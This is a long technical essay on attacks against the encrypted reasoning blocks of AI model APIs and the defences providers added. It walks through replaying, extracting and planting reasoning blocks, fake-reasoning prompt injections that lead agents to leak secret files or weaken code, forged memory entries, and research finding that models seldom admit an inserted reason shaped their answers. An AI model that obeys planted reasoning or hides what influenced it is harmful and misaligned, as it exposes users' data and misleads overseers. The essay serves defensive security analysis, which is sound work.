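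They also give no success rates, so the two working examples show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Even a low average rate wouldn't be very reassuring, because an attacker could test a block in private before publishing it. But a planted rule about presentations has no effect in a session that doesn't involve one, and an attacker can't know what a stranger will ask for next.

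The researchers made the blocks themselves and don't say whether the continued sessions ran under a different account. They showed separately that strangers' blocks could be read. They don't report an attack on a real user, and Panfilov and colleagues say the providers' fixes also stopped this attack.

They also write that the attack leaves no plain text for a monitor to catch, which is true of the instruction but not of its effects. The script for the closing slide contains the upload command, which anyone who read the script before running it could have noticed. The research agent had to use a tool to send its notes, and the client can log and block tool requests. A monitor that looks for unexpected uploads might therefore stop the attack without reading any reasoning.

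### Why a model trusts its own thinking

In an ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. Providers train models to treat such material as information, not commands. A reasoning trace is different because the model is supposed to act on the conclusions in it.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had agents summarize a web page that contained a hidden instruction to send a file of secrets to an outside server. On its own, the instruction succeeded in 0–2% of attempts with every model except gpt-oss-20b, which had a rate of 26%. When the page also contained text that imitated the model's reasoning and justified the instruction, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

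In a separate test with harmful chat requests, fake reasoning worked about as often with absurd justifications as with plausible ones (60% and 63%). But when the researchers reworded the fake reasoning without changing its argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The models were apparently responding to the style rather than the argument. Measurements inside gpt-oss-20b support this, since the model represented text in its reasoning style as its own thinking even when a label marked it as the user's.

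These attacks used ordinary text, not genuine reasoning blocks. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) came closer to simulating a planted block by also varying whether the text carried the markers that normally enclose a model's reasoning. They placed the text in a business document that an agent had to summarize. The table shows how often the agent gave an outsider access to secret files, then how often it put a hidden weakness into shared code.

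| Text in the document | MiniMax-M2.5, markers | MiniMax-M2.5, no markers | GLM-5.2, markers | GLM-5.2, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the model's own style | 42%, 50% | 8%, 10% | 16%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| Reasoning in the other model's style | 20%, 14% | 6%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. The result for ordinary instructions is much clearer, because they failed in all 400 runs. The advantage of the model's own style is harder to interpret, because Illendula and colleagues took that text from traces in which the same model had worked out how to do the harmful task. The plan in that text may have helped as well as the style.

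The two studies disagree somewhat about markers. Ye and colleagues found that style overrides them, while on MiniMax the markers made the attack about five times as effective. A genuine block should benefit from both markers and style, because the server puts its contents where the model's reasoning belongs and a model from the same provider wrote them. I therefore expect planted blocks to be at least as persuasive as imitations, but nobody has measured this. I am cautious because imitating a different model's style had weak results, and o4-mini may not reason much like GPT-5.6 Sol.

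### What an ordinary injection lets people see

Users can inspect an ordinary injection. Even if the attacker hid it in white letters on a white page, a program that extracts the text will still find it, and the user can delete it. A reasoning block contains no text that the user or a program on the user's machine can search.

The agent is also more likely to warn its user about an ordinary injection than about one that imitates the model's own reasoning. In the experiments by Illendula and colleagues, the agent's final answer mentioned ordinary injected instructions in 82–100% of runs, depending on the condition. It mentioned instructions with the model's own style and reasoning markers in at most 32% of runs. The agents in these tests worked with readable text, and a suspicious user could still have opened the document.

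Opaque reasoning also makes it harder to investigate an attack. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a system that finds the source of an injection by linking an agent's recorded reasoning to its tool calls. The system is less effective without the reasoning. In an exploratory test on 45 attacks whose text had been stored in an earlier session, it found the entry point more than 85% of the time, although the researchers left this result out of their formal evaluation. An investigator with encrypted blocks could see that an agent uploaded a file, but would need the provider's help to find out which block caused the upload.

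### Whether opacity makes a block safer

One could object that readable reasoning is worse, because anyone who holds it can rewrite it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, show that this is a serious problem. They asked three open-weight models 50 questions whose answers almost always included a particular element. For example, the models almost always named Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. When the researchers inserted a thought about leaving that element out into the reasoning trace, the share of answers that included it fell from over 99% to 7–44%, depending on the model and the reason given.

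In a small comparison, the model attributed the omission to the user when the inserted thought was in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the thought was in the reasoning trace.

The researchers also asked the models why they had left the element out. The models acknowledged the inserted reason in 1–18% of cases when it was absurd, such as hatred of humans, and in 14–71% when it was milder. So asking an agent whether something strange is influencing it is not a dependable check. But these were harmless questions about lists, which give a model little reason to resist, so the figures probably overstate how easily an edited trace would lead to a dangerous action.

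Agents that store their reasoning for later tasks have a similar weakness. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who could write to an agent's memory but not control the agent. In their medical example, forged entries recorded that somebody had already checked the patient data, so the agent imported new data without checking it. Across several kinds of agent, such attacks succeeded in up to 100% of trials without a defence.

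The forged entries also carried labels that named the agent as their source and marked them as verified, so a filter that relied on those labels let the entries through. A label that anyone can write isn't evidence of provenance, or even of authenticity. An authentication tag would have been evidence of authenticity, because an attacker without the key can't compute one for a forged entry.

The claim that an unalterable block is safer has some merit, but the protection comes from the tag, which works just as well on readable text, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's signed thinking. Encryption adds secrecy, which mainly serves the provider, and prevents the user from inspecting the text.

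| Form of the text | Can the user read it? | Can an outsider write it directly? | Can an outsider reuse a genuine copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in a web page | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Plain-text reasoning | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Readable reasoning with a tag | Yes | No | Yes, unless the server checks the context |
| Encrypted reasoning block | No | No | Yes, unless the server checks the context |

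An attacker can also get around protection against changes by requesting genuine blocks. Suppose an attacker wants Ana's model to treat 11 AM as its own earlier choice. Altering Ben's block would fail, but the attacker can ask the model to plan a taxi for a 1 PM flight and will receive a genuine block that contains 11. With one request for each hour of the day, the attacker could collect 24 genuine blocks and use whichever one they need.

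The tag forces the attacker to get the provider's model to write the text. The model may refuse, and the provider can see the request and suspend the account. The attacker can choose any model whose blocks the victim's model will read, so how much this helps depends on the most compliant of them.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces could also make attacks harder, but an approximate imitation can evidently still work. The most successful text in the MiniMax experiments came from the model's own traces, which an attacker can't look up if the provider hides them. Ye and colleagues also tested o4-mini and three GPT-5 models, whose raw traces are hidden. On a standard set of harmful chat requests, forged reasoning worked over 80% of the time with o4-mini and 17–52% of the time with the GPT-5 models, compared with 0–4% for the usual attacks.

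Developers can also screen readable text automatically, which they can't do with an encrypted block. Karamchandani and colleagues built a filter that looks for structural signs of forged reasoning, and it reduced the success rate of their attack to as little as 0%. It raised no false alarms on 326 genuine traces, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 1%. They haven't tested the filter against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

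I think readable reasoning with a tag is safer for the user than an encrypted block if both have the same checks on context. But an encrypted block is safer than untagged plain text when the main danger is someone rewriting the user's history.

### Keeping foreign blocks out

Green advises developers to sanitize what outsiders can insert into a conversation, and in particular to prevent an application's users from adding their own structured data to the chat history.

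A simple way for the shop's assistant to do this is to accept nothing but text from the browser. The shop's server stores the reasoning blocks by conversation and adds them before it calls the model. If the browser sends a block, the server discards it. As long as the shop keeps its customers' conversations apart, it then knows where every block came from without reading any.

Reasoning blocks are easier to filter than ordinary prompt injections. A reasoning block has its own type and fields in the API, so a program can recognize it reliably, whereas a malicious sentence can take almost any form.

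Removing reasoning markers from ordinary text is a different and much less reliable measure. Illendula and colleagues gave three models a database of invented customers and a rule against disclosing it, then tried to get round the rule with fake reasoning. Without the markers, leaks fell from 13.4% to 3.8% of runs on GLM-5.3-Flash, but only from 13.5% to 9.8% on Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next showed no clear change. A developer who filters out foreign blocks therefore still has to deal with text that merely sounds like reasoning.

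Someone who continues a stranger's session has no trusted copy of the reasoning blocks to compare them with. The safest approach is to remove all reasoning blocks and compaction items before the first request and let the model continue from the visible history. The model loses some continuity, and the visible history can still contain an ordinary prompt injection. Some providers have begun to reject blocks outside their original context, but a user can't tell from the block itself whether the server will check.

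Foreign blocks need to be removed before the model reads them. Once it has, it may repeat a planted instruction in its new reasoning, which the server will encrypt in a new block that belongs to the user's conversation. Deleting the original block may then not be enough, and the user should go back to the last point before it entered the session or start again without any of the later reasoning.

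## Ways to tie a block to its context

A server can identify which account sent a request and which model should answer it, but it can identify where a reasoning block came from only if it recorded the origin when it made the block. Providers can write the origin into the block's associated data. They can also keep the reasoning on their own machines, let blocks expire, or train models not to repeat what they have read. Each defence stops some attacks but also removes something that honest developers use.

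### Keeping the reasoning on the server

Panfilov and colleagues suggest keeping the reasoning state on the server and giving the client only a random identifier. They argue that this rules out replay and extraction, because the client no longer holds the reasoning. But the client can still replay the identifier. If the API lets a developer continue a stored Opus conversation with Haiku, Haiku reads the reasoning just as it would from a block. A stranger who finds an identifier in a published log can also continue the conversation this way, unless the server checks which account sent it.

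Server-held state needs the same account and model checks as a block. Its advantages are that the server assembles the history, so nobody can insert a foreign block into the middle, and that the provider can permanently delete the reasoning.

But the provider then has to store customers' data, which zero data retention forbids, and developers can't take the reasoning elsewhere. The developer in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* couldn't move a conversation between projects for this reason. A short storage period reduces the privacy problem. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a test feature that keeps a conversation on the server, lets it expire five minutes after the last request and deletes it within an hour of its last use. That is long enough for most tool loops, but not if a person approves an action the next morning.

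### Checking the account, the model and the conversation

Account binding puts the account identifier in the associated data. It adds the least overhead of these checks because the server doesn't have to store anything. According to Panfilov and colleagues, it prevents all attacks across accounts.

Account binding does not stop attacks within one account. Someone who has Haiku repeat Opus's reasoning uses only their own account, and the customers of a shop's chat assistant all share the shop's account. Anthropic says account binding also makes it harder for distillers to move their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

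Tying a block to an account causes problems for gateways and for people who change accounts mid-task, such as the Codex user who had switched to an API key. Providers can reduce these problems by treating related accounts as one, as Anthropic does automatically for accounts that belong to the same parent organization. However, linking more accounts lets more colleagues read each other's blocks.

Model binding restricts which models can read a block. Panfilov and colleagues suggest rejecting any block that a different model wrote, which would also stop a developer from moving a task to a better model. One-way rules such as Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 are less strict, but a newer model isn't necessarily harder to persuade than the one that wrote the block.

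Conversation binding makes a block valid only when it follows the history that produced it. Anthropic's version checks the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the set of tools and every earlier message. The client sends all of these with each request anyway, so the server can check them without storing the conversation. Anthropic says it wants to stop people from replaying reasoning under new and possibly hostile instructions.

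Developers can no longer freely edit the history. Some programs put the current time into the system prompt with every request, or add a reminder for one turn and then remove it. Both edits invalidate the blocks that follow them. A link to "the latest screenshot" also invalidates later blocks when the picture changes, because the check covers the picture and not its address.

Users can still add messages at the end, since otherwise no conversation could continue. An attacker can therefore send a whole conversation unchanged and add a request to repeat the reasoning. For a single question with a single block, the attacker only has to include the question.

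Conversation binding has a useful side effect for people who publish logs. If a developer replaces an API key in a tool result with a placeholder before publishing, the edit invalidates every later reasoning block for anyone who doesn't know the key, provided the server enforces the check for all accounts. Blocks before the edit still work. Blocks with a secret that never appeared in the visible text also still work, because the developer had no reason to edit anything.

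### Expiry, revocation and refusals

The server can also record when it made a block and reject it after, say, seven days. Strangers could then read only recent logs. This wouldn't hinder a distiller, who can use a block seconds after receiving it, but the server would also reject the block of a developer who resumes a task after two weeks.

With revocation, the provider rejects specific blocks that it believes were stolen or misused. Panfilov and colleagues suggest watching for accounts that send the same block in many unrelated sessions or cause many decryption errors. The list of revoked blocks could be small. At 16 bytes per identifier, a list of all 315,320 blocks in their scan would take about 5 megabytes. It is harder to discover that a block needs revoking before somebody has read it.

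The remaining defence is to train models to recognize and refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. It is the only one that applies when the right account sends a complete conversation to the right model. Panfilov and colleagues call it an unsolved problem for future training.

Refusals can also affect honest developers. On several models, Anthropic may refuse requests for the model to explain its reasoning in its answer, and it tells developers to read the summary in the thinking block instead. Anthropic says it measures few false positives for these refusals, but gives no figures. Since late September 2026, it has charged for them even when the model produces no output, so attackers now pay for failed attempts too.

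The table compares the defences when a provider uses each alone. The last column covers the case where someone resends a complete conversation and adds a request for the reasoning.

| Defence | Reading one's own blocks through a weaker model | Reading a stranger's blocks | Planting a block | Replaying a whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-held state | No | Yes, if the server checks the account | Mostly | Only against other accounts, with the same check |
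| Account binding | No | Yes | Only blocks from other accounts | Only against other accounts |
| Conversation binding | Hardly | Only if the log is incomplete or edited | Yes, unless the attacker supplied the whole history | No |
| Model binding | Yes, if weaker models are excluded | Only through excluded models | Only blocks the victim's model can't read | Only through excluded models |
| Expiry | No | After the time limit | After the time limit | After the time limit |
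| Revocation | After detection | After detection | After detection | After detection |
| Retiring a key | Old blocks only | Old blocks only | Old blocks only | Old blocks only |
| Training models to refuse | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

The three bindings work well together because they have different gaps. Even with all three, a distiller can replay their own conversation to the model that produced it, and then only that model's refusal to reveal the reasoning protects it.

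### Chaining the blocks

Developers regularly fork a conversation to try a different continuation, compact it when it gets too long, and move it to a cheaper model. Panfilov and colleagues worry that binding a block to the complete transcript would break these operations, so they propose using a hash chain to tie each block only to its account, its session and the block before it.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, in such a way that nobody can find two texts with the same number. In a hash chain, each number also depends on the previous one. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes such a chain for recording what AI agents do. If *e*<sub>j</sub> is the *j*th entry in the record and ℓ<sub>j</sub> is its link, then

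ℓ<sub>j</sub> = *H*(*e*<sub>j</sub> ∥ ℓ<sub>j−1</sub>),

where *H* is the hash function and ∥ means joining two texts end to end. Deleting, inserting or moving an entry changes every later link. The server signs the last link when the session ends, so nobody can cut entries off the end either.

Panfilov and colleagues' formula uses the same symbol for a block's reasoning and for the hash that the server attaches to the next block. With *r*<sub>n</sub> for the reasoning in block *n*, *h*<sub>n</sub> for the hash in its associated data, *u* for the account and *s* for the session, it becomes

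*h*<sub>n+1</sub> = *H*(*u* ∥ *s* ∥ *H*(*r*<sub>n</sub> ∥ salt<sub>2</sub>) ∥ salt<sub>1</sub>).

When the client returns the blocks, the server decrypts block *n*, computes *h*<sub>n+1</sub> from it and uses the result as associated data to decrypt block *n* + 1. If the client has inserted a different block between them, the tag doesn't match.

The salts are extra values, and the paper doesn't say what they are for or where the server keeps them. They probably prevent people from guessing what a trace contains. Associated data isn't secret, so without a salt, anyone who knew that a trace contained only the hour of a taxi could hash all 24 hours and see which result matched. The salt prevents this only if the client doesn't know it. The server could put it in the encrypted part of the block.

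In this form, the hash depends on the previous block's reasoning but not on the previous block's own hash. Agents often repeat themselves. If blocks 2 and 5 both contain only "run the tests again", a client could delete blocks 3 to 5, and block 6 would still fit after block 2. The server can prevent this by using a new salt for every block or, as in the agent record, by including the previous hash:

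*h*<sub>n+1</sub> = *H*(*u* ∥ *s* ∥ *H*(*r*<sub>n</sub> ∥ *h*<sub>n</sub> ∥ salt<sub>2</sub>) ∥ salt<sub>1</sub>).

A more serious gap is that the formula leaves out the visible messages, although the paper says the chain also binds the user's turns. An attacker could keep all the blocks in order and rewrite everything around them. Elsewhere, the researchers suggest including the prompt and the earlier conversation in the tag, which would close this gap but bring back the problems with editing.

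A session identifier gives limited protection when the server stores nothing. Such a server learns the account from the login, but it has to take the session identifier from the client or from the block. It can then check that all the blocks in a request come from one session, but not that this is the session the user thinks they are in.

### Forking, compacting and downgrading four blocks

Suppose an agent has produced four reasoning blocks in session 5 of account 17, and a single number represents the reasoning in each. The server computes a toy hash for each block by adding 17, 5, three times the previous block's number and seven times that previous block's hash, then keeping the last two digits. The first block has no predecessor, so its hash is 17 + 5 = 22.

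| Block | Reasoning | Hash in the associated data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 + 3 × 10 + 7 × 22 = 206, so 06 |
| 3 | 25 | 22 + 3 × 4 + 7 × 6 = 76 |
| 4 | 8 | 22 + 3 × 25 + 7 × 76 = 629, so 29 |

If the client deletes block 2, the server calculates from block 1 that the next hash should be 06. Block 3 has 76, so the server rejects it.

The developer then goes back to block 2 and tries a different repair. The model produces a new third block with the reasoning 31. Its hash is also 76, because it follows the same block 2. The hash of the fourth block on this branch is 22 + 3 × 31 + 7 × 76 = 647, or 47. Both branches are valid, but the client can't mix them, because the old block 4 has the hash 29 and the new branch requires 47.

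The server can allow this fork without storing anything, but without stored state it can't distinguish an honest fork from an attack. In both cases, the client sends a valid beginning of a conversation and adds something new. If a chain allows forks at any point, an attacker can return to any of those points and ask for the reasoning.

Compaction is harder because once the developer replaces blocks 1 and 2 with a summary, the server can no longer calculate the 76 in block 3. The server could accept the first remaining block without checking its predecessor. Anthropic's rule allows something similar. Each thinking block records the one before it, but the client may remove blocks from the front of the history. Blocks 3 and 4 would pass together, and so would block 4 alone. If the client removed only block 2, blocks 3 and 4 would both fail. The client would still have to send the earlier visible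 messages unchanged or let Anthropic's server do the compacting.

Finally, the developer moves the task from Opus to Haiku. Nothing in the chain depends on the model, so Haiku can read all four blocks and add a fifth, whose hash is 22 + 3 × 8 + 7 × 29 = 249, or 49. Panfilov and colleagues treat such a downgrade as another kind of fork. The downgrade also allows the extraction they demonstrated. They say the chain makes extraction much harder because the attacker needs the full session instead of one block. But each session in their own test was a single programming problem, so the full session may well have contained only one block.

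The proposal therefore has to be combined with model binding, so the developer loses the reasoning when moving to Haiku. The chain can still survive, because the server can decrypt and check blocks 1 to 4 without showing them to Haiku, then attach Haiku's new block after block 4. If the developer later returns to Opus, Opus can read all five. Anthropic similarly advises developers who change models to keep sending every block and let the API drop those the current model can't read.

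### Order, full integrity and the Merkle tree

Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a scheme could have, two of which concern order. Their ordering property requires that the server can verify that a block came after any block it depends on. A sequence of blocks 1, 3 and 4 can satisfy this property even though block 2 is missing. Full integrity, which is stricter, requires each block to follow its immediate predecessor, so the missing block violates it.

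Compaction requires more computation under full integrity. After deleting block 2, the server would have to give block 3 the hash 06 and block 4 the hash 22 + 3 × 25 + 7 × 6 = 139, or 39, and then encrypt both again. In a session with 500 blocks, deleting the second would mean rehashing and re-encrypting the 498 after it.

Checking only the order of blocks takes much less work. Without forks, the server could number the blocks and check that the numbers increase. If the sequence can fork, the server must also check which branch a block belongs to, since the old block 4 could otherwise follow the new block 3. The simple chain can't be used to check order once a block is missing, because the server can't recompute the next hash.

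The researchers therefore recommend a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For four blocks, the server computes one hash for each, *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m*<sub>4</sub>. It then computes

*m*<sub>12</sub> = *H*(*m*<sub>1</sub> ∥ *m*<sub>2</sub>), *m*<sub>34</sub> = *H*(*m*<sub>3</sub> ∥ *m*<sub>4</sub>) and root = *H*(*m*<sub>12</sub> ∥ *m*<sub>34</sub>).

After compaction, the client can send *m*<sub>12</sub> in place of the first two blocks. The server hashes blocks 3 and 4, combines the result with *m*<sub>12</sub> and compares it with its stored root. If they match, blocks 3 and 4 are unaltered, belong to this session, are in the correct positions and have nothing missing between them. The server can check this without re-encrypting anything.

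The tree stays practical for long sessions, since showing that one block belongs to a session of 1,000 takes about ten hashes. But it only covers blocks, so it can't show that the summary describes the deleted part correctly. A client could replace blocks 1 and 2 with an invented summary, and the root would still match.

### Why a block has to work more than once

The paper's third property, monitoring for leaked reasoning, is unrelated to order. Under the fourth, the server must never accept the same block twice, within a session or across sessions.

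Enforcing the fourth property literally would break every tool loop with more than one tool call, because each request contains the whole history. In the four-block conversation, the client sends block 1 with the second request and again with the third, fourth and fifth. Across all the requests, it sends ten blocks, six of which are repeats. The server would therefore reject requests that follow Anthropic's instructions for tool loops.

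A workable rule would limit how often a client can continue from the same point without limiting how often it can send a block. The server stores the latest hash of each conversation and accepts a request only if its chain of blocks ends at that hash. After answering, the server replaces the stored hash with the new one. The client can then resend block 1 any number of times, as long as all the later blocks follow it. Compaction would need the Merkle root or a new starting point.

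Even this rule would cause trouble if the connection failed after the server had answered, because the client would repeat its request after the conversation had already advanced on the server. The server would have to recognize the identical request and return the stored answer or generate a new one. The provider would also have to permit legitimate forks, perhaps through a separate request that it can count.

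The rule wouldn't stop extraction either, because the attacker's first request for the reasoning is a valid continuation. But it would make repeated attempts harder. In the earlier example, 50 attempts with a 1 in 20 chance each gave the attacker about a 92% chance of at least one success. If the provider allowed only five forks from each point, that chance would fall to about 23%.

An attacker limited to one attempt per trace would need 20 original traces on average to recover one. At $20 per million output tokens, 20 traces of 12,000 tokens each cost $4.80. The attacker could also keep asking in the same conversation after a refusal. The earlier refusals would then be in the model's context, which may or may not make it more likely to refuse again.

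### How much the server has to remember

The server doesn't need any memory to check a block's account, model, age and preceding conversation, or the order of the blocks in a request. The request or the block contains everything the server needs.

The server needs memory to know whether a conversation is up to date. Blocks 1 and 2 form a valid chain on their own, and nothing in them shows that blocks 3 and 4 exist. Giving the client a signed copy of the latest root wouldn't help, because the client could send an older signed root instead.

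*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses a similar chain for the opposite purpose, to let customers verify that a provider ran the advertised model. Each proof refers to the conversation's previous state and its new one. The customer would have to remember the latest state to notice if the provider returned to an older one, whereas with reasoning blocks the provider has to remember it because the client might go back.

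A server that adds blocks to a Merkle tree needs to store little data, only the roots of the tree's complete subtrees. A session with 47 blocks, the average in the scan of public logs, has five such roots, because 47 = 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1. At 32 bytes each, they take up 160 bytes. If a typical block contains 8 kilobytes of text, storing the reasoning itself would take 376 kilobytes, more than 2,000 times as much. A billion such sessions would need 160 gigabytes for the hashes, compared with 376 terabytes for the reasoning.

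Coordination would probably be a bigger problem than storage. If two requests continue the same conversation at once in different data centres, the servers have to agree on which came first. Every request would need to read and update a shared record, so a server with only the key could no longer answer on its own. Customers with zero data retention would also have to accept that the provider keeps a hash of their conversation, though a properly salted hash wouldn't reveal the content.

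The stateless checks seem to offer the better tradeoff. They stop strangers from reading or planting blocks and prevent weaker models from accessing stronger models' reasoning. Storing the latest hash mainly limits repeated attempts, which a provider can also limit by watching for suspicious accounts.

### Blocks that are already public

New checks can't protect old blocks that don't record where they came from. Suppose Ana published a log last year, and both she and a stranger now send the server a block from it. The two copies are identical and don't contain Ana's account number, so the provider has to accept both or reject both unless it kept a separate record. Anthropic introduced an account check with Claude Sonnet 5.5 but doesn't apply it to blocks from earlier models, so the problem remains for those blocks.

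Panfilov and colleagues conclude that providers have to retire the old keys. Using a new key for new blocks isn't enough if the server still accepts the old one. Once the server rejects every block made under the old key, strangers can't have a model read the published blocks, but Ana can't resume her session with its reasoning either.

Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes a small-scale case in which existing blocks stopped passing verification. On 23 January 2026, Claude conversations that moved between Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex failed with signature errors. Anthropic fixed the problem for new requests that morning but could not repair the blocks customers had already saved, and it warned that responses from an eight-hour window might still fail on other platforms.

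For customers with large archives, Panfilov and colleagues propose a transition period in which the server would accept both old and new blocks, and customers could submit old transcripts for re-signing. The provider would decrypt the reasoning in each old block and encrypt it again with the account and session attached.

As long as the server accepts old blocks in ordinary requests, strangers can keep using them. Accepting them only for re-signing would be safer, since that doesn't require a model to read them. Ana would then have to convert her session before resuming it, but a stranger couldn't ask a model about the session in the meantime.

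The provider also has to verify that Ana owns the session. The researchers make this a condition but don't explain how to check it, and the old block can't prove ownership. If the provider believed whoever asked, a stranger could submit Ana's published log and receive blocks that are valid under the stranger's account. Billing records might help, since the provider charged an account for a specific number of reasoning tokens at a specific time. If the records don't clearly identify the owner, refusing to re-sign is the safer choice.

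After the transition, the provider should delete the old key so that nobody can steal it. Changing the key every year could also let the provider do without a shared record of every nonce. Panfilov and colleagues want the server to make sure that it never uses a nonce twice, which could require such a record. But if the server picks 12-byte nonces at random and makes a billion blocks a day, the chance of any repetition within a year is less than one in a million.

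## How providers and developers choose

In May 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic treated replayed reasoning blocks as a security problem. By late November, both companies ignored or rejected many blocks used outside their original context. The rules differ between the two companies and between models, and Anthropic's can also differ between customers who use the same model. Developers have to know which rules apply to them, and are sometimes better off without a reasoning block.

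### From Green's report to the fixes

Matthew Green reported his replay results through the companies' bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Neither company accepted the results as a flaw, and he took their replies as permission to publish *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Anthropic's judgement is understandable, because he had no practical attack at that point.

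Panfilov and colleagues then turned replay into several practical attacks. They informed Microsoft, Hugging Face and the affected providers before publishing. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks had stopped working by August.

The blocks had the same weakness in May and in July, but by July there was more evidence of it. Green had shown one number from one block, whereas the later team had recovered about 2,000 test traces and 182 credentials. Panfilov and colleagues regard the providers' quick response as proof that the flaw was serious. The response does show that the providers wanted to fix the flaw, but not which harm worried them. OpenAI describes its current restrictions as a safeguard against distillation. Anthropic gives the same reason for its own, and also cites users' privacy, but only for its account check.

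It's also unclear how the providers protected their older models. The researchers say providers tightened their checks, for example by tying a block to its conversation and to the model that produced it. But Anthropic's published conversation check began with Fable 5.1 in September and doesn't cover Opus 4.8 or Haiku 4.5, the two models in the researchers' main example. OpenAI's published check for edited history began with GPT-6.2. The summer fixes for older models must therefore include unpublished checks or rely on something else. Anthropic mentions classifiers that detect distillation and limits on moving reasoning to less capable models. A user with an old log can't tell which of these measures protects it or whether the protection will last.

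### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic introduced its conversation and account checks over about ten weeks in autumn 2026.

| Claude model | Release | Conversation check | Account check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
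| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | All accounts | Yes |

Anthropic first enforced the conversation check on new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic said that later models would enforce the check for everyone, but the three 5.5 models still exempted older accounts. Opus 5.5 can therefore answer an edited conversation sent from an older account but return an error when the same conversation comes from a new one. A company that tests its software only with an old account may not notice the problem until a customer with a new account complains.

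By default, the server rejects the whole request if the history has been edited. The client can ask it to drop the affected reasoning instead. The server then removes the first block that fails and every thinking block after it, and lists the removed blocks in its response. Anthropic doesn't charge for them. If blocks come from an unlinked account, or from a model whose reasoning the current model can't read, the server drops them and continues without an error.

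Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from other Claude models, but under the one-way rule for model switches, even Fable 5.1 can't read Fable 5.2's reasoning. Anthropic documents this behaviour for its own API and for Claude on Google's cloud.

Anthropic's advisor tool, which lets one model consult another during a task, has a similar restriction. Any model that supports the tool can consult Fable 5.2, but Fable 5.2 can only consult itself or Mythos 5.2. A developer therefore can't use the tool to get a second opinion from Opus on work that Fable is doing.

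### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI has similar checks, but its server removes the reasoning instead of rejecting the request. The table compares both companies' newest models as of late November 2026.

| What the client does | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a message at the end | Keeps the reasoning | Keeps the reasoning |
| Rewrites an earlier tool result | Error, or drops later reasoning | Drops later reasoning |
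| Deletes a whole earlier message | Error, or drops later reasoning | Keeps the reasoning |
| Moves to a less capable model | Drops the reasoning | Drops the reasoning |
| Uses another organization's account | Drops it unless the accounts are linked | Drops the reasoning |

GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 treat deletions differently, which affects developers who shorten conversations. Suppose a conversation has 40 turns and the client cuts the first 30. GPT-6.2 can still use the reasoning in the last ten, but Fable 5.2 can't. If the client replaces the missing turns with a summary, OpenAI's server should drop the reasoning too, because the summary is new text in front of it. OpenAI's rule is more convenient, but it gives an attacker more freedom to separate reasoning from the conversation that produced it.

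OpenAI has a further check for applications with many users. A developer can attach a "safety identifier" to each request to label the end user who made it. From GPT-6.2 on, the server removes reasoning that it produced under one label if the client sends it back under a different label, or if only one of the two requests has a label. In the earlier example of a shop whose customers all share its account, this would stop one customer's block from working in another customer's chat. But the shop has to use the labels, because the check allows reasoning to pass between two unlabeled requests.

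When Kankute and colleagues investigated their gateway's failures in February 2026, OpenAI's API returned an error for blocks from the wrong organization. OpenAI now says it removes them. If removal has fully replaced the error, a badly routed request will succeed, but the model will answer without its earlier reasoning. Gateway operators may find this harder to notice than an error. OpenAI's responses can list each removed item with the reason, so operators should record that list.

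OpenAI's guide is inconsistent about whether reasoning survives a switch to a less capable model in the same family. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna as examples of models that can reuse each other's reasoning, but also says that such a switch removes it. Developers should assume that moving from Sol to Luna loses the reasoning unless they have tested it.

As of late August 2026, Google's guide to thought signatures set out no comparable limits on accounts, models or edited history. Yet Google had already blocked the extraction attacks, so its servers or models must have some defense that the guide doesn't describe. Developers who use Gemini would be wise not to edit earlier messages either, in case Google adds a conversation check of its own.

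### What the rules cost developers

Anthropic's conversation check mainly affects programs that shorten or correct a conversation while it is still running. The simplest kind of compaction, which replaces the entire history with a summary, still works because no old thinking remains. Many programs instead summarize the older turns and keep the recent ones word for word. This fails because Claude produced the recent thinking from the full history rather than the summary.

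Clients that write the summary in the background have the same problem. Suppose an agent is at step 20 when the client starts to summarize and at step 25 when the summary is ready. The thinking from steps 21 to 25 belongs to the old history, so it becomes invalid when the client swaps in the summary. The client can either remove that thinking or make the agent wait for the summary.

Anthropic also offers to compact conversations on its server. Since 14 September, developers have been able to request this at any time, keep recent turns word for word and preserve the thinking in them. They can also supply their own instructions for the summary. But they then depend on a feature that one provider is still testing for something their own program used to do.

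Some of the edits that Anthropic now restricts were already expensive. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5.1, but $0.25 per million for tokens read from the prompt cache. A program that puts the current time at the start of every prompt can't reuse the cached history that follows. With a history of 50,000 tokens, that costs $0.50 per request instead of about $0.01. The developer can save most of this money by leaving the prompt unchanged and adding the time in a new message at the end, which also keeps the thinking valid.

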